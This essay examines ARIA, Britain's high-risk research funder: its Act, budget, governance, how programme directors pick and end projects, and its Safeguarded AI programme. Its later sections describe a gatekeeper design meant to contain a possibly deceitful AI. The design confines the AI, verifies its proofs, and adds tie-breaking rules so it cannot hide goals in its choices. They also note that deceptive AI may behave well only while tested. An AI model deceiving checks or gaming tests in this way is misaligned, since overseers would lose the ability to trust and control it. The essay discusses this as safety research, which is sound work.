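# ARIA's programme-director model and the funding of AI safety research

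## What ARIA is and what the law allows it to risk

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific and technological research too speculative for most other funders. It hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for three to five years and gives each tens of millions of pounds to spend on a research idea of their own. By March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes, in fields from plant biology to robotics. One programme, Safeguarded AI, deals with the safety of artificial intelligence. David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by "davidad", set it up to obtain mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do. Whether this is a sensible way to fund AI safety research depends partly on how much freedom programme directors have, which depends first on the terms on which Parliament created the agency.

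### Origins

ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which dates from 1958 and had a large part in the development of the internet, personal computing and mRNA vaccines. Dominic Cummings argued on his blog that Britain needed its own version, and he later became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street. Brightwell recounts in *Thinking allowed* that Cummings persuaded the prime minister to take up the idea. The government announced the agency on 19 February 2021, according to Winter's *UK Announces “High-Risk, High-Reward” Research Development Agency*. The legislation followed a year later, and ARIA was legally established on 25 January 2023.

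Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, had been a programme director at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency modelled on DARPA, but he was wary of comparing ARIA with DARPA. He told Brightwell that people admire "the myths of Darpa". DARPA works for the armed forces, whereas ARIA has no set field. Parliament debated giving it a narrow one and decided against it, so the agency's own staff choose which areas to fund. Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Gur in February 2026, came from DARPA, where she ran the Information Innovation Office. Her specialisms include formal methods, the use of mathematics to check that software behaves as it should, which is close to the subject of Safeguarded AI.

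### What the Act permits

ARIA's legal basis is the UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. Section 3, a single sentence headed "tolerance to failure", provides that in exercising its functions ARIA "may give particular weight to the potential for significant benefits" from research "that carries a high risk of failure".

Section 3 says "may", so it permits ARIA to take risks but doesn't require it to. An ARIA that funded only safe, incremental work would not be in breach. The agency's leaders tend to put it more strongly. Matt Clifford, the founding chair, who has since resigned, wrote in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk, which overstates the text. Section 3 does help ARIA justify taking risks. Public bodies have to show value for money, which is normally hard for a body whose projects mostly fail. Giving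 evidence for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Clifford said that having the risk appetite in statute helped in dealings with the National Audit Office, which audits ARIA's accounts. He thought an agency without such a clause would find the same work much harder.

Section 2 requires ARIA to "have regard to the desirability" of acting for the benefit of the United Kingdom by contributing to the economy, promoting science and invention in the country, or improving the quality of life there. This is a soft duty, because ARIA must consider these benefits but may still decide the other way. Under the same section, ARIA's activities need not take place in the UK. Gur told MPs that foreign applicants had to convince the agency of a British benefit, either because their work would make the programme more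 likely to succeed or because they planned to do research in the country. In the year to March 2026, 14.6% of ARIA's awards by value went abroad. This is consistent with the "more than 80%" for UK-based teams that the minister Kanishka Narayan gave in a parliamentary answer, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026). American partners have since become a matter of dispute.

In its policy paper for ARIA, the UK government anticipated that most programmes might miss their aims. Clifford went further in his evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024), saying he would be comfortable if all but one of the early programmes failed to meet their stated objectives. He later told MPs that ARIA should not start a programme unless its success would justify the agency's existence even if every other programme failed.

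Suppose ARIA funds fifteen programmes at £50 million each, or £750 million in total. If one succeeds and fourteen produce nothing, the success must be worth fifteen times its own cost for the portfolio to break even, and more once staff and offices are paid for. A director who takes this seriously will pass over useful but modest results and aim for something enormous. The high failure rate also makes the agency hard to judge from outside, because one would expect a run of early failures whether it was good or bad. Clifford warned the Lords that an organisation in this position might disguise its failures to report a better success rate.

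ARIA's tolerance for failure covers research and very little else. "Our risk appetite on the financial side is zero," Clifford told MPs. ARIA's written risk framework is slightly less absolute. ARIA rates its appetite as "high" for programme and project results and "low" for financial losses, fraud, security, safety, legal compliance and environmental damage. Its appetite for budgeting risk is "medium" because directors have to be free to cut projects and move the money at short notice, so the agency may well under- or overspend in a given year. ARIA can therefore accept the failure of a £50 million programme but has to account for every mistaken payment. In 2025–26 it recorded fruitless payments of £20,492 and one suspected fraud that turned out to be an error.

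### Money and control

ARIA's first budget was £800 million over five years. The 2025 spending review gave ARIA at least £1 billion for 2025 to 2029, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. In September 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, compared ARIA's £1 billion over five years with DARPA's $4 billion a year. On those figures, ARIA's annual budget is roughly a fifteenth of DARPA's.

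ARIA's spending on research and development rose from £16.5 million in 2024–25 to £128.5 million in 2025–26, so most of the research it has paid for is very new. Parliament authorised total spending of £183.9 million for 2025–26, and the agency spent £152.3 million. ARIA says it does not try to use up its limit, because it scales, changes or stops work as evidence comes in. At the end of March 2026 it had live research agreements worth £514.1 million.

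The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drew up with the agency, lets ARIA, "not ministers", decide its programme portfolio. People with relevant technical expertise allocate the money to projects. A public body normally has to make a new business case for each large commitment, but the Treasury approved a single business case for the whole of ARIA's first multi-year settlement. ARIA still needs permission for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive", a standard Treasury category, but in its case the category does not cover novel or contentious research.

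Kit Malthouse, a former minister on the Commons committee, doubted that the Treasury's involvement would end there. In his experience, officials supervise a body most closely when it draws down its cash. Clifford and Gur replied that ARIA's finance team explains to the Treasury's what the money is for, and that nobody approves or refuses the drawdown at that point. Malthouse suggested that this amounted to "Send us 100 million quid, no questions asked", and Clifford more or less agreed.

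ARIA's board does not choose programmes or projects. It sets the agency's overall appetite for risk and monitors its finances, while the chief executive approves what the programme directors propose. Ethical oversight is advisory. The board has a committee for ethics and social responsibility, and a programme on cooling the climate has a panel of outside experts who may publish their concerns at any time, but neither can stop a project. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this was deliberate, because he did not want decisions "ultimately made by committee".

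The government keeps a few powers over ARIA. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and other non-executive members of the board, may demand information, and may give directions in the interests of national security, which ARIA must obey. The *ARIA independence agreement* from BEIS, the business department that first sponsored the agency, limits the minister's role to essentials of this sort. Parliament also barred any minister from dissolving ARIA for ten years after the Act, until 2032, and even then both Houses would have to agree. But the Act does not guarantee ARIA's income, because section 4 allows the Secretary of State to make grants to the agency but does not require it. The government has promised a formal review of ARIA's performance after ten years of operation, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

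ARIA's sponsoring department has changed twice. DSIT had taken over from the business department by February 2023, and in July 2026 the UK government broke DSIT up, as set out in *Machinery of Government changes*. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which ARIA now names on its website as its sponsor. The AI Security Institute, the state's centre for testing advanced AI, went to the Cabinet Office. ARIA and the institute, the two public bodies that fund AI safety work in Britain on a significant scale, therefore answer to different departments, though they have had a collaboration agreement since July 2025.

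ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may ask a British public body for its records. DARPA has no such exemption from the American equivalent, as Onwurah pointed out. Clifford defended ARIA's exemption by saying that answering requests would weigh heavily on a small staff and that ARIA publishes far more than it has to. Under the framework agreement, DSIT requires the agency to name the recipients of its programme funding, except on national security grounds, to give the regional spread of the money, and to comply with the separate rules on environmental information. But outsiders cannot compel ARIA to release its internal assessments, such as a director's reasons for dropping a project, so anyone who wants to know how well the model works has to rely heavily on what the agency chooses to publish.

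### Directors, spaces and programmes

A programme director's first task is to define an opportunity space, a broad area in which ARIA thinks breakthroughs are possible and neglected. ARIA's *How we work* requires that the area matter greatly to society, be under-explored for its importance, and be ripe for new people or resources. The director then designs a programme within that space, a coordinated set of projects usually with a budget of £50 million to £80 million, and publishes a programme thesis explaining its aims and reasoning. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds Creators, and they can be anything from a doctoral student to a large company. The director can also award opportunity seeds outside the programme, which are grants of up to £500,000 for single exploratory projects.

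One programme director, Suraj Bramhavar, is an electrical engineer who had worked in a start-up. His opportunity space, Nature Computes Better, is based on the idea that computer designers could exploit the ways natural systems process information. His programme, Scaling Compute, has one hard target, which is to cut the cost of AI hardware to a thousandth of its present level. He chose that target after talking to the large computing companies, because the reduction was big enough to change their investment plans but too far off for them to attempt themselves.

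Clifford calls the job a hybrid of chief executive, venture capitalist and principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research grant). Gur told Brightwell that ARIA first asked applicants what they would do with £50 million to change the future of the UK. The first cohort of eight directors was in post by August 2023, and three quarters of them came mainly from universities. For the second, Gur wanted more people from industry and start-ups. ARIA's *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025) introduced eight "entrepreneurial researchers", who started that April. Applications for a third cohort closed on 28 September 2026. Fisher told candidates that they did not need a fully formed plan, and set a finalists' day for 10 December and a start date in May 2027.

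Terms last three to five years, and the stated reason is to keep the agency from becoming set in its ways. Gur told MPs that ARIA should always feel something like a start-up and should have to test the assumptions it made a few years before against what has happened since. He added that at the frontier of a field, parts of any thesis will probably be out of date by the time a term ends. Allison Gardner, an MP on the committee who has worked in research, objected that new experimental work can take three years just to get its apparatus running, and she thought ARIA was reproducing the short funding cycles that researchers already suffer from. Gur conceded the tension and said that a good programme might lead to a second or a third. Clifford replied that if nobody else will pick up the work after three to five years, that is itself a failure.

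Short terms also mean that directors will soon be looking for jobs, quite possibly with organisations they have funded. When Malthouse asked in September 2025 what would prevent this, ARIA had conflict-of-interest rules for serving directors but was still writing rules for departing ones. Gur did not expect any of the first cohort to leave for at least another 18 months.

Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, has mostly been funded by philanthropic funders and grant committees. A philanthropic funder, which may be a foundation, a single donor or a fund with several donors, gives private money and can decide as it likes, whether through its staff, its own panel, or regrantors, individuals who receive a sum to give away on their own judgement. At a grant committee, reviewers comment on researchers' proposals, and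 a panel scores or discusses them and decides jointly which to support, so a proposal generally has to satisfy several people. Defending his own agency, Gur complained that committees turn conservative and settle on "the lowest common denominator". An ARIA director also takes outside reviews, but can back a proposal that the reviewers ranked lower if it fits the thesis better and the chief executive approves.

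## How a programme director chooses projects and stops them

A new programme director spends the first months at ARIA looking for a programme to run, a period the agency calls discovery. Many arrive with a favourite idea. Gur told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that directors in the second cohort had to come up with at least one other idea before they could work on their favourite. Jenny Read, a vision scientist from Newcastle, joined to apply her subject to robotics, but by the end of discovery she had decided to concentrate on hardware.

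Gur described another case to Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research organisations, in an interview that the Good Science Project republished. Angie Burnett, a plant physiologist, began with the problem of food security and noticed that synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms, was advancing much faster in human health than in crops. The synthetic biologists she approached told her that plants were too difficult. She held a workshop for about 50 people from both fields. Most participants knew roughly five of the others, and none of the synthetic biologists had talked to the plant scientists. At least two people who had thought plants a waste of time later formed collaborations, and Burnett launched a programme called Synthetic Plants.

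That is a chief executive's account of a success, but there is also independent evidence that narrowly targeted funding draws researchers into a subject. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who won energy grants shifted their research closer to the grant's topic than similar scientists who had not won one. The shift was largest for grants from ARPA-E, the American energy agency where Gur once worked, and smaller where a funder had issued only a general call.

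### From thesis to funded projects

Directors with a programme in mind publish a thesis and invite ethical and technical comments through an online form. They then ask the chief executive for a budget and permission to launch. Gur told MPs that he expected to turn down at least one of the next six or seven requests as not yet good enough. Clifford had worried that eight directors might produce only four programmes, but in the end every director in the first cohort got one.

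An open call for proposals follows. Directors keep "creative control" over how and whom they fund, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, and this extends to what applicants must submit. In early 2025 Safeguarded AI was offering £14.2 million for software and user interfaces. Software teams mainly had to describe their track record and ways of thinking. They did not need a full technical design, because others were still working out the theory they would implement. Dalrymple also split the programme's early theoretical work into many small awards. Gur said that DARPA managers who advise ARIA's directors tend to object to making so many awards, but that small ones made sense for theory that many people would develop in the open.

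After outside reviewers comment, the director chooses projects by how well they fit the programme's thesis. Gur recalled reviewers asking how ARIA could refuse the most distinguished person in a field, and a director replying that a postdoctoral researcher's idea was closer to what the programme needed.

Opportunity seeds involve less paperwork. When Gur spoke to Gilliam, applicants wrote three pages and heard back within three weeks. In one call, about 23% of applicants were undecided when asked where they would like to do the work if they won. Gur took this as a sign that some researchers would leave their current institution if a funder let them.

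Exploring Climate Cooling has had the most elaborate outside scrutiny of any ARIA programme. Its expert panel could ask for any information about the projects, reviewed every proposal the director wanted to fund, and sent its recommendations to Gur. The panel may criticise the programme in public but has no veto. Gur thought that a veto would narrow the range of research that ARIA funds. Without one, a single executive can overrule the experts on a contentious subject and risk only embarrassment from their public criticism.

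### Seven spaces fixed in advance

In the summer of 2026 ARIA stopped having new directors begin by defining their own opportunity spaces. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, Fisher announced seven that the agency had already chosen: Nature-Inspired Computation; Programmable Physiology; Trust Everything, Everywhere; Adaptive Machines; Resilient Climate and Ecosystems; Abundant Manufacturing; and Scalable Neural Interfaces. The third cohort will be the first to work this way from the start. Existing programmes continue as planned.

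Fisher wrote that earlier programme directors spent their first months defining a space, while new ones can start looking for researchers on day one. If defining a space took six months, that took up a sixth of a three-year term. She also found that directors in separate spaces kept arriving at the same technologies and engineering problems, so the boundaries between spaces had stopped being useful.

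Programme directors lose the freedom to define their own field. They still design the programme and choose the projects, and ARIA says it will add opportunity spaces as new frontiers emerge, but a director whose idea lies outside the current seven will presumably have to persuade the agency to make room for it. Gur told Gilliam that he wasn't worried about whether Synthetic Plants was the right programme, since nobody can know in advance which speculative bet will succeed. In his view, ARIA could go wrong only by betting in an unproductive direction, and the purpose of an opportunity space was to get the direction right. If he is correct, the choice of space was the most important judgement a director made, and ARIA now makes it before the director arrives.

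Dalrymple's space was called Mathematics for Safe AI. None of the seven spaces has AI safety in its title. The closest is probably Trust Everything, Everywhere, which is about helping humans and machines to "thrive together". It could include a second AI safety programme, but it does not require ARIA to start one.

### What discretion changes

Suppose four reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 9, 9, 3 and 3, and the second gets 7 from everybody. The averages are 6 and 7, so a funder that ranks by average score picks the second. A director may pick the first, because two experts thought it outstanding and the other two may be wrong. The other two may instead have spotted a fatal flaw, but if one huge success can make up for many failures, a fair chance of something outstanding is worth more than the near-certainty of something good. Gur wanted ideas that divide people. He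 told Gilliam that an idea everyone likes adds no variety to what gets funded, and that an idea nobody likes is probably bad.

ARPA-E is a good place to check whether directors choose this way, because it collects outside scores for full proposals but lets its directors depart from them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. Each proposal had an average of three reviews, scored on a five-point scale. They called a funded project "promoted" if it would not have won on average score alone. In a programme that funded nine projects, for example, this meant any funded project that was not among the nine highest-scoring proposals.

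Of the 165 completed projects in their sample, 55% were promoted. The figure would have been nearer 69% if directors had ignored the reviewers' scores, so directors gave the scores some weight. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 under strict ranking.

Directors also tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, those with a wider spread of scores were more likely to be selected, although this result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A more robust finding was that directors favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer and were not put off by a hostile one. In the invented example, they would tend to choose the proposal scored 9, 9, 3 and 3. They were also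 more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative", even after allowing for its score.

Some of this may reflect a desire for a mixture of technical approaches rather than boldness. Several directors said in interviews that they wanted this mixture so that a programme would not depend on one approach. A battery programme, for instance, chose nine winners from 74 applicants and backed new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Outside reviewers typically saw about six proposals each, so they could not judge the balance of the whole programme.

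Did the promoted projects do worse? On publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference. The main exception was that projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. But 165 projects is a small sample. For projects promoted on their average score, the margin of error on patent applications is wide enough to hide a difference of 20 points in either direction. The oldest projects were only about six years old, too, and ARPA-E exists to transform the energy system, which takes decades. (Kearney, as he discloses, invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

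A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what became of the high-scoring proposals the directors rejected, so the study can't show whether directors choose better than a ranking would. A later report by the US National Academies compared funded projects with rejected ones, and Grist reported that the funded ones were much more likely to win patents and further investment. That could be because the directors chose well or because the money helped, and a committee with the same money might have had the same result.

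### Changing and ending projects

Every quarter, ARIA's directors ask each team whether its project is still likely to contribute to the programme and whether the team is working as intensively as expected. They rate projects red, amber or green. Gur told MPs that the agency celebrates red ratings because they mean it is learning something and can adapt. His main example was Suraj Bramhavar, the first director to launch a programme, who concluded within six months that two of his projects were not what he had thought. By September 2025, ARIA had moved to shut them down, in discussion with the teams.

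Shutting down two projects is a modest start. Gur told Gilliam that ARIA would eventually have to find the 5% of its work that looked most valuable, expand it tenfold and shrink the rest. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agency was not yet at the stage of moving money towards what works, though he expected to have much more to say about this at the next hearing. The Safeguarded AI programme has since cancelled a call for machine-learning work, which is a bigger change of plan than Bramhavar's.

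ARPA-E, which has a longer record, seldom ends projects early. It uses the same three colour ratings, with yellow in place of amber. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a 2017 assessment that drew on data from Goldstein and Kearney, counted 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or just under 6%. An earlier count, which Physics Today reported from the agency's acting director, was 18 out of 362. Directors rated projects green in 55% of project quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. A red project had a 66% chance of being red again the next quarter and only a 5% chance of going straight to green. Some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row, and a rule that ended projects automatically after two reds would have ended those too.

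ARPA-E's directors mostly change projects. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. In an earlier paper, *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. They also found that projects whose time or budget had been cut produced less in the short term than other projects that ended up a similar size. The directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have reduced their output.

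The director who decides whether to stop a project is often not the one who chose it. About 70% of ARPA-E projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed the projects. A new director may well find it easier to end a project because they never argued for it.

### The odds across a portfolio

ARIA can tolerate the failure of individual projects because it judges itself on the whole portfolio. Clifford's test is that any one programme should justify the agency if it alone succeeded, but the test does not establish how likely even one success is. Suppose ARIA runs 15 programmes, each with the same independent probability p of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^15, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^15. That is about 79% if p is 10%, and about 54% if p is 5%.

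These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows p, the chance that a programme succeeds. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, former DARPA programme manager Adam Russell puts the unofficial consensus at between 5% and 30% of programmes. At 5%, an agency that has done everything right still has a 46% chance that 15 programmes will all fail. Gur told MPs that ARIA probably needed at least a dozen opportunity spaces, and perhaps 20, in its first decade. Running 20 programmes at 5% would raise the chance of at least one success from 54% to 64%.

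The formula also assumes that programmes succeed or fail independently, which overstates the chance of at least one success if they share a risk. For example, all 15 programmes might rely on one technology that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each programme has a 20% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each programme's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success drops from 79% to 48%, because a single failure can now stop all 15.

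ARIA's programmes cover subjects as varied as plants, brains and computers, but one chief executive approves them all, and most will need investors when they end. Fisher observes that directors keep converging on the same enabling technologies. That is a good reason to group the programmes into seven spaces, but it also suggests that programmes in the same space could succeed or fail together, since they can share mistakes as well as what they learn.

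### Whether patience pays

The best-known evidence on whether researchers do better work when their funder tolerates failure comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The institute, a large American non-profit, supports chosen scientists for years at a time, gives them freedom to experiment and does not penalise early failure. According to Slate, it had appointed the investigators in the study between 1993 and 1995. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and defined deliverables, and were harder to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes investigators went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research changed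 direction in ways that suggested new ideas.

The scientists were not randomly assigned to their funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks people it expects to succeed, and statistical matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure. Its investigators also got prestige and flexible money, so it is hard to say how much the institute's patience contributed. The scientists studied were star biologists, so the findings may not apply to anyone else.

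A further difficulty is that ARIA tolerates failure differently from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute is patient with individual scientists, whereas ARIA accepts failures across its portfolio but sometimes ends projects quickly. A team can lose its place within six months because the director has had second thoughts. Manso's theory, as the National Academies summarise it, is that exploration needs long horizons and tolerance for failure, while strict termination rules suit incremental work. ARIA's defenders could reply that its directors end projects because they no longer fit the programme, not to punish bad results. That is a fair distinction, but I doubt it would reassure a researcher who has just hired staff for a project that could be ended.

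*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission on early-stage technologies, before progress accelerates. There, a director who can see the whole programme may know better than any one team which approach to drop. When nobody yet knows the right goal, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's approach of trusting the scientist seems stronger.

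### Learning from failure

Russell, who also led the American health agency ARPA-H in its first months, thinks that tolerating failure is not enough, because a failure is useful only if people can tell why it happened. He calls this "intelligible failure". He wants agencies to record how likely their programme managers think each programme is to succeed, hold a post-mortem afterwards, and track failure rates. They could then tell a good bet that lost from a bad decision. He admits that agencies avoid this because critics can't attack them over things they never measured.

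ARIA meets part of this standard. A published thesis is a dated record of what a director expected and why, which anyone can later compare with what happened. The quarterly ratings give ARIA a running record of when a project went wrong. The agency has also published the proposals and contracts for Exploring Climate Cooling.

ARIA does less well at explaining its decisions. Gur did not tell MPs which two projects Bramhavar was closing or what he had learned about them, so other researchers could not learn from the example. When an MP asked about the first cohort's failures, Gur answered that the only failure he recognised was seeing that something wasn't working and not acting. This is a healthy attitude for a manager, but it makes the agency's judgement almost impossible to fault, because a collapsed project counts as learning as long as someone responds to it.

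Forecasts would help most for individual projects, because ARIA's fifteen programmes are too few to judge it by, but it has funded more than 200 teams. If directors gave each project a probability of meeting its aims, about a fifth of those rated at 20% should succeed. If nearly all of them did, the directors would be choosing safer projects than they thought, and if none did, they would be overestimating the projects' chances. Either result would be clear years before anyone could tell whether a programme had changed the world.

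For now, ARIA relies on people's memories for much of the explanation of why it funded a project. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that if he and the 16 directors sat round a table, one of them would know exactly why ARIA had funded any given project. Gur has since left, and the directors will eventually leave too.

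## Safeguarded AI, from first thesis to change of course

AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release largely by testing it. They put many questions to it, or ask skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and release it if it behaves well enough. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis for his ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) objected that such tests can reveal a danger but give little confidence that there isn't one, because users will try things that no tester thought of. He wanted a proof that, for every starting condition C in a defined set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some small number p.

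Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, argued that very little research went into such guarantees because most people thought they were either impossible or too slow to be worth having.

### How the gatekeeper would work

Suppose the operator of an electricity grid wants an AI system to decide, minute by minute, how much power each generator and battery should supply. The most capable AI available might do this very well, but nobody can be sure what else it would do. Under Dalrymple's plan, the operator would never connect that AI to the grid and would use it only to design something simpler.

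Engineers begin with a world model, a mathematical description of the grid, which less capable AI models help to write. It covers demand, the output of each wind farm, the capacity of each line and what happens when equipment breaks. Some uncertainties have known odds, such as the usual error in a demand forecast, but where nobody can give odds, the world model includes only a range of possibilities. People have to read and approve the world model, so the modelling language must be readable by both people and computers.

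The next component is a safety specification, which defines what the operator will accept. It might require that the chance of a blackout on any day be less than 1 in 10,000, from any permitted starting state. One of Dalrymple's own examples requires that the chance of the AI controller harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing be below 1 in 10,000.

The powerful AI, confined to a secure environment, then receives the model and the specification. It produces a controller, perhaps a small neural network that only balances the grid, and a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification.

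In one type of certificate, based on what mathematicians call a supermartingale, the AI supplies a function B that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never below 0, and it is at least 1 for any state that counts as a blackout. The certificate must also show that, under the proposed controller, the expected value of B never rises from one moment to the next. The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the value of B at the start. If B starts at 0.0001, it would have to grow at least ten-thousandfold to reach a blackout, and a non-negative score that does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing that.

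Finding such a function for a real grid could be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. A small program, which people have formally verified in advance, checks the certificate. A sound checker will reject a false proof even if the AI that wrote it is deceitful. If the program accepts the certificate, the operator installs the controller. If not, the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

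If many controllers meet the specification, a deceitful AI could still choose among them for its own reasons and might hide something in the choice. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple proposed adding tie-breaking rules until only one solution qualifies. He guessed that between 5% and 12% of GDP could eventually depend on problems specified this tightly.

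### The money and the teams

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and divided it into three technical areas. Scaffolding (TA1) was to produce the modelling language, the checker and the software around them. ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but funded 22 projects, mostly at universities. Many of the researchers work in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics used to describe how parts combine into wholes. Software and user interfaces were allotted £14.2 million, with a decision due after 12 months on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Another six teams studied social and legal questions, such as how to combine the views of people who disagree about acceptable risk.

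Machine Learning (TA2) was to adapt the most advanced AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers. ARIA planned to give a single £18 million award for this work to a British non-profit. Dalrymple saw that a method for building AI systems that reliably meet any specification would also work for people whose specifications were harmful. ARIA therefore barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly and wanted strict security and an independent board.

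Applications (TA3) was to try the method on real problems. Teams would first find out what customers needed, and ARIA would then choose two to four application areas in which to build a deployable product by the end of 2027.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, became the programme's Scientific Director. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, he was to advise on the whole programme, particularly Applications and Machine Learning. In his own research, he was looking for efficient ways to give high assurance that an AI system won't take harmful actions.

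Dalrymple loosened the programme's standard of proof early. In an August 2024 revision, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2*, he widened the Machine Learning area to include estimates with "merely asymptotic" guarantees, provided they used adversarial training. Such estimates approach the right answer as computing power grows, but at any given moment they may be wrong by an unknown amount. The change allowed more approaches, but with a weaker guarantee than the danger score gives.

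Dalrymple also hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with guarantees. He thought they might do so if this approach ended the period of acute danger within 15 years and, in the meantime, yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified model, cooperation could then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by breaking away alone.

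### What a proof leaves out

A certificate applies to the world model, not the grid itself. If the engineers assumed that power lines fail independently, an ice storm that brings down five at once could cause a blackout even though the proof is valid. The specification can also be wrong. A controller required only to avoid blackouts could meet that requirement by disconnecting a hospital, if the specification doesn't count planned disconnections as blackouts.

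The main objection to formal guarantees for AI is a problem engineers have long faced. They can prove that the software in a car or a spacecraft does what its designers specified, but not that the car won't crash. Biology is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Bengio and others, includes the example of a machine for making DNA that would carry a bound on the risk of harmful products. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on AI safety, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

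Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge the problem, defining their guarantee as holding relative to the world model. They argue that testing has the same weakness and others, since an adversary may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and a deceptive AI may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Dalrymple's thesis adds practical defences. The model can use a range of probabilities where the exact odds are unknown, experts review every change to the model, and software monitors the running system for signs that the model no longer matches reality. If that happens, a backup controller with stronger guarantees can take over.

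Later defenders of the approach correctly stress that AI is making proofs much easier to write, but this does not make the world model any more accurate. Even if an AI could prove everything provable about the grid model, its proofs would not account for the ice storm, because the model leaves it out.

The dispute therefore depends a good deal on the application. Dalrymple wanted early applications to involve systems that scientists already understand, can measure, and can predict without tiny differences in starting conditions overwhelming the result. Grids and supply chains arguably qualify. The effects of an unfamiliar molecule on the human body or a persuasive chatbot on an election do not, and these are closer to what people fear from advanced AI. A guaranteed grid controller would have been a considerable achievement, but it would have left most of the dispute unresolved.

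### Stopping the machine-learning work

ARIA never awarded the £18 million for the Machine Learning area. The first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare full bids over three and a half months, and warned that the agency might fund none of the bids. The second call was open to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages and at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders.

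Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would probably select no team. Dalrymple said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November, that it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive, when they called him. The deadline suggests that this happened in or around September, two months before the public explanation.

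Dalrymple changed course even though no project had gone wrong. His reason was that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also measured capabilities beyond his forecasts. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help. The agency had partly anticipated this, and had asked applicants to predict how much general progress in AI would improve their results anyway.

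If Dalrymple's forecast was right, ARIA was clearly right to stop, because an £18 million organisation would have spent two years catching up with products it could buy. ARIA had paid the first-phase teams to write their proposals, but stopping left any other applicant who had spent the summer writing 50 pages and looking for £3.6 million with nothing for the work.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple had wanted them only for controlling physical systems such as grids, but now hoped to use them on software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

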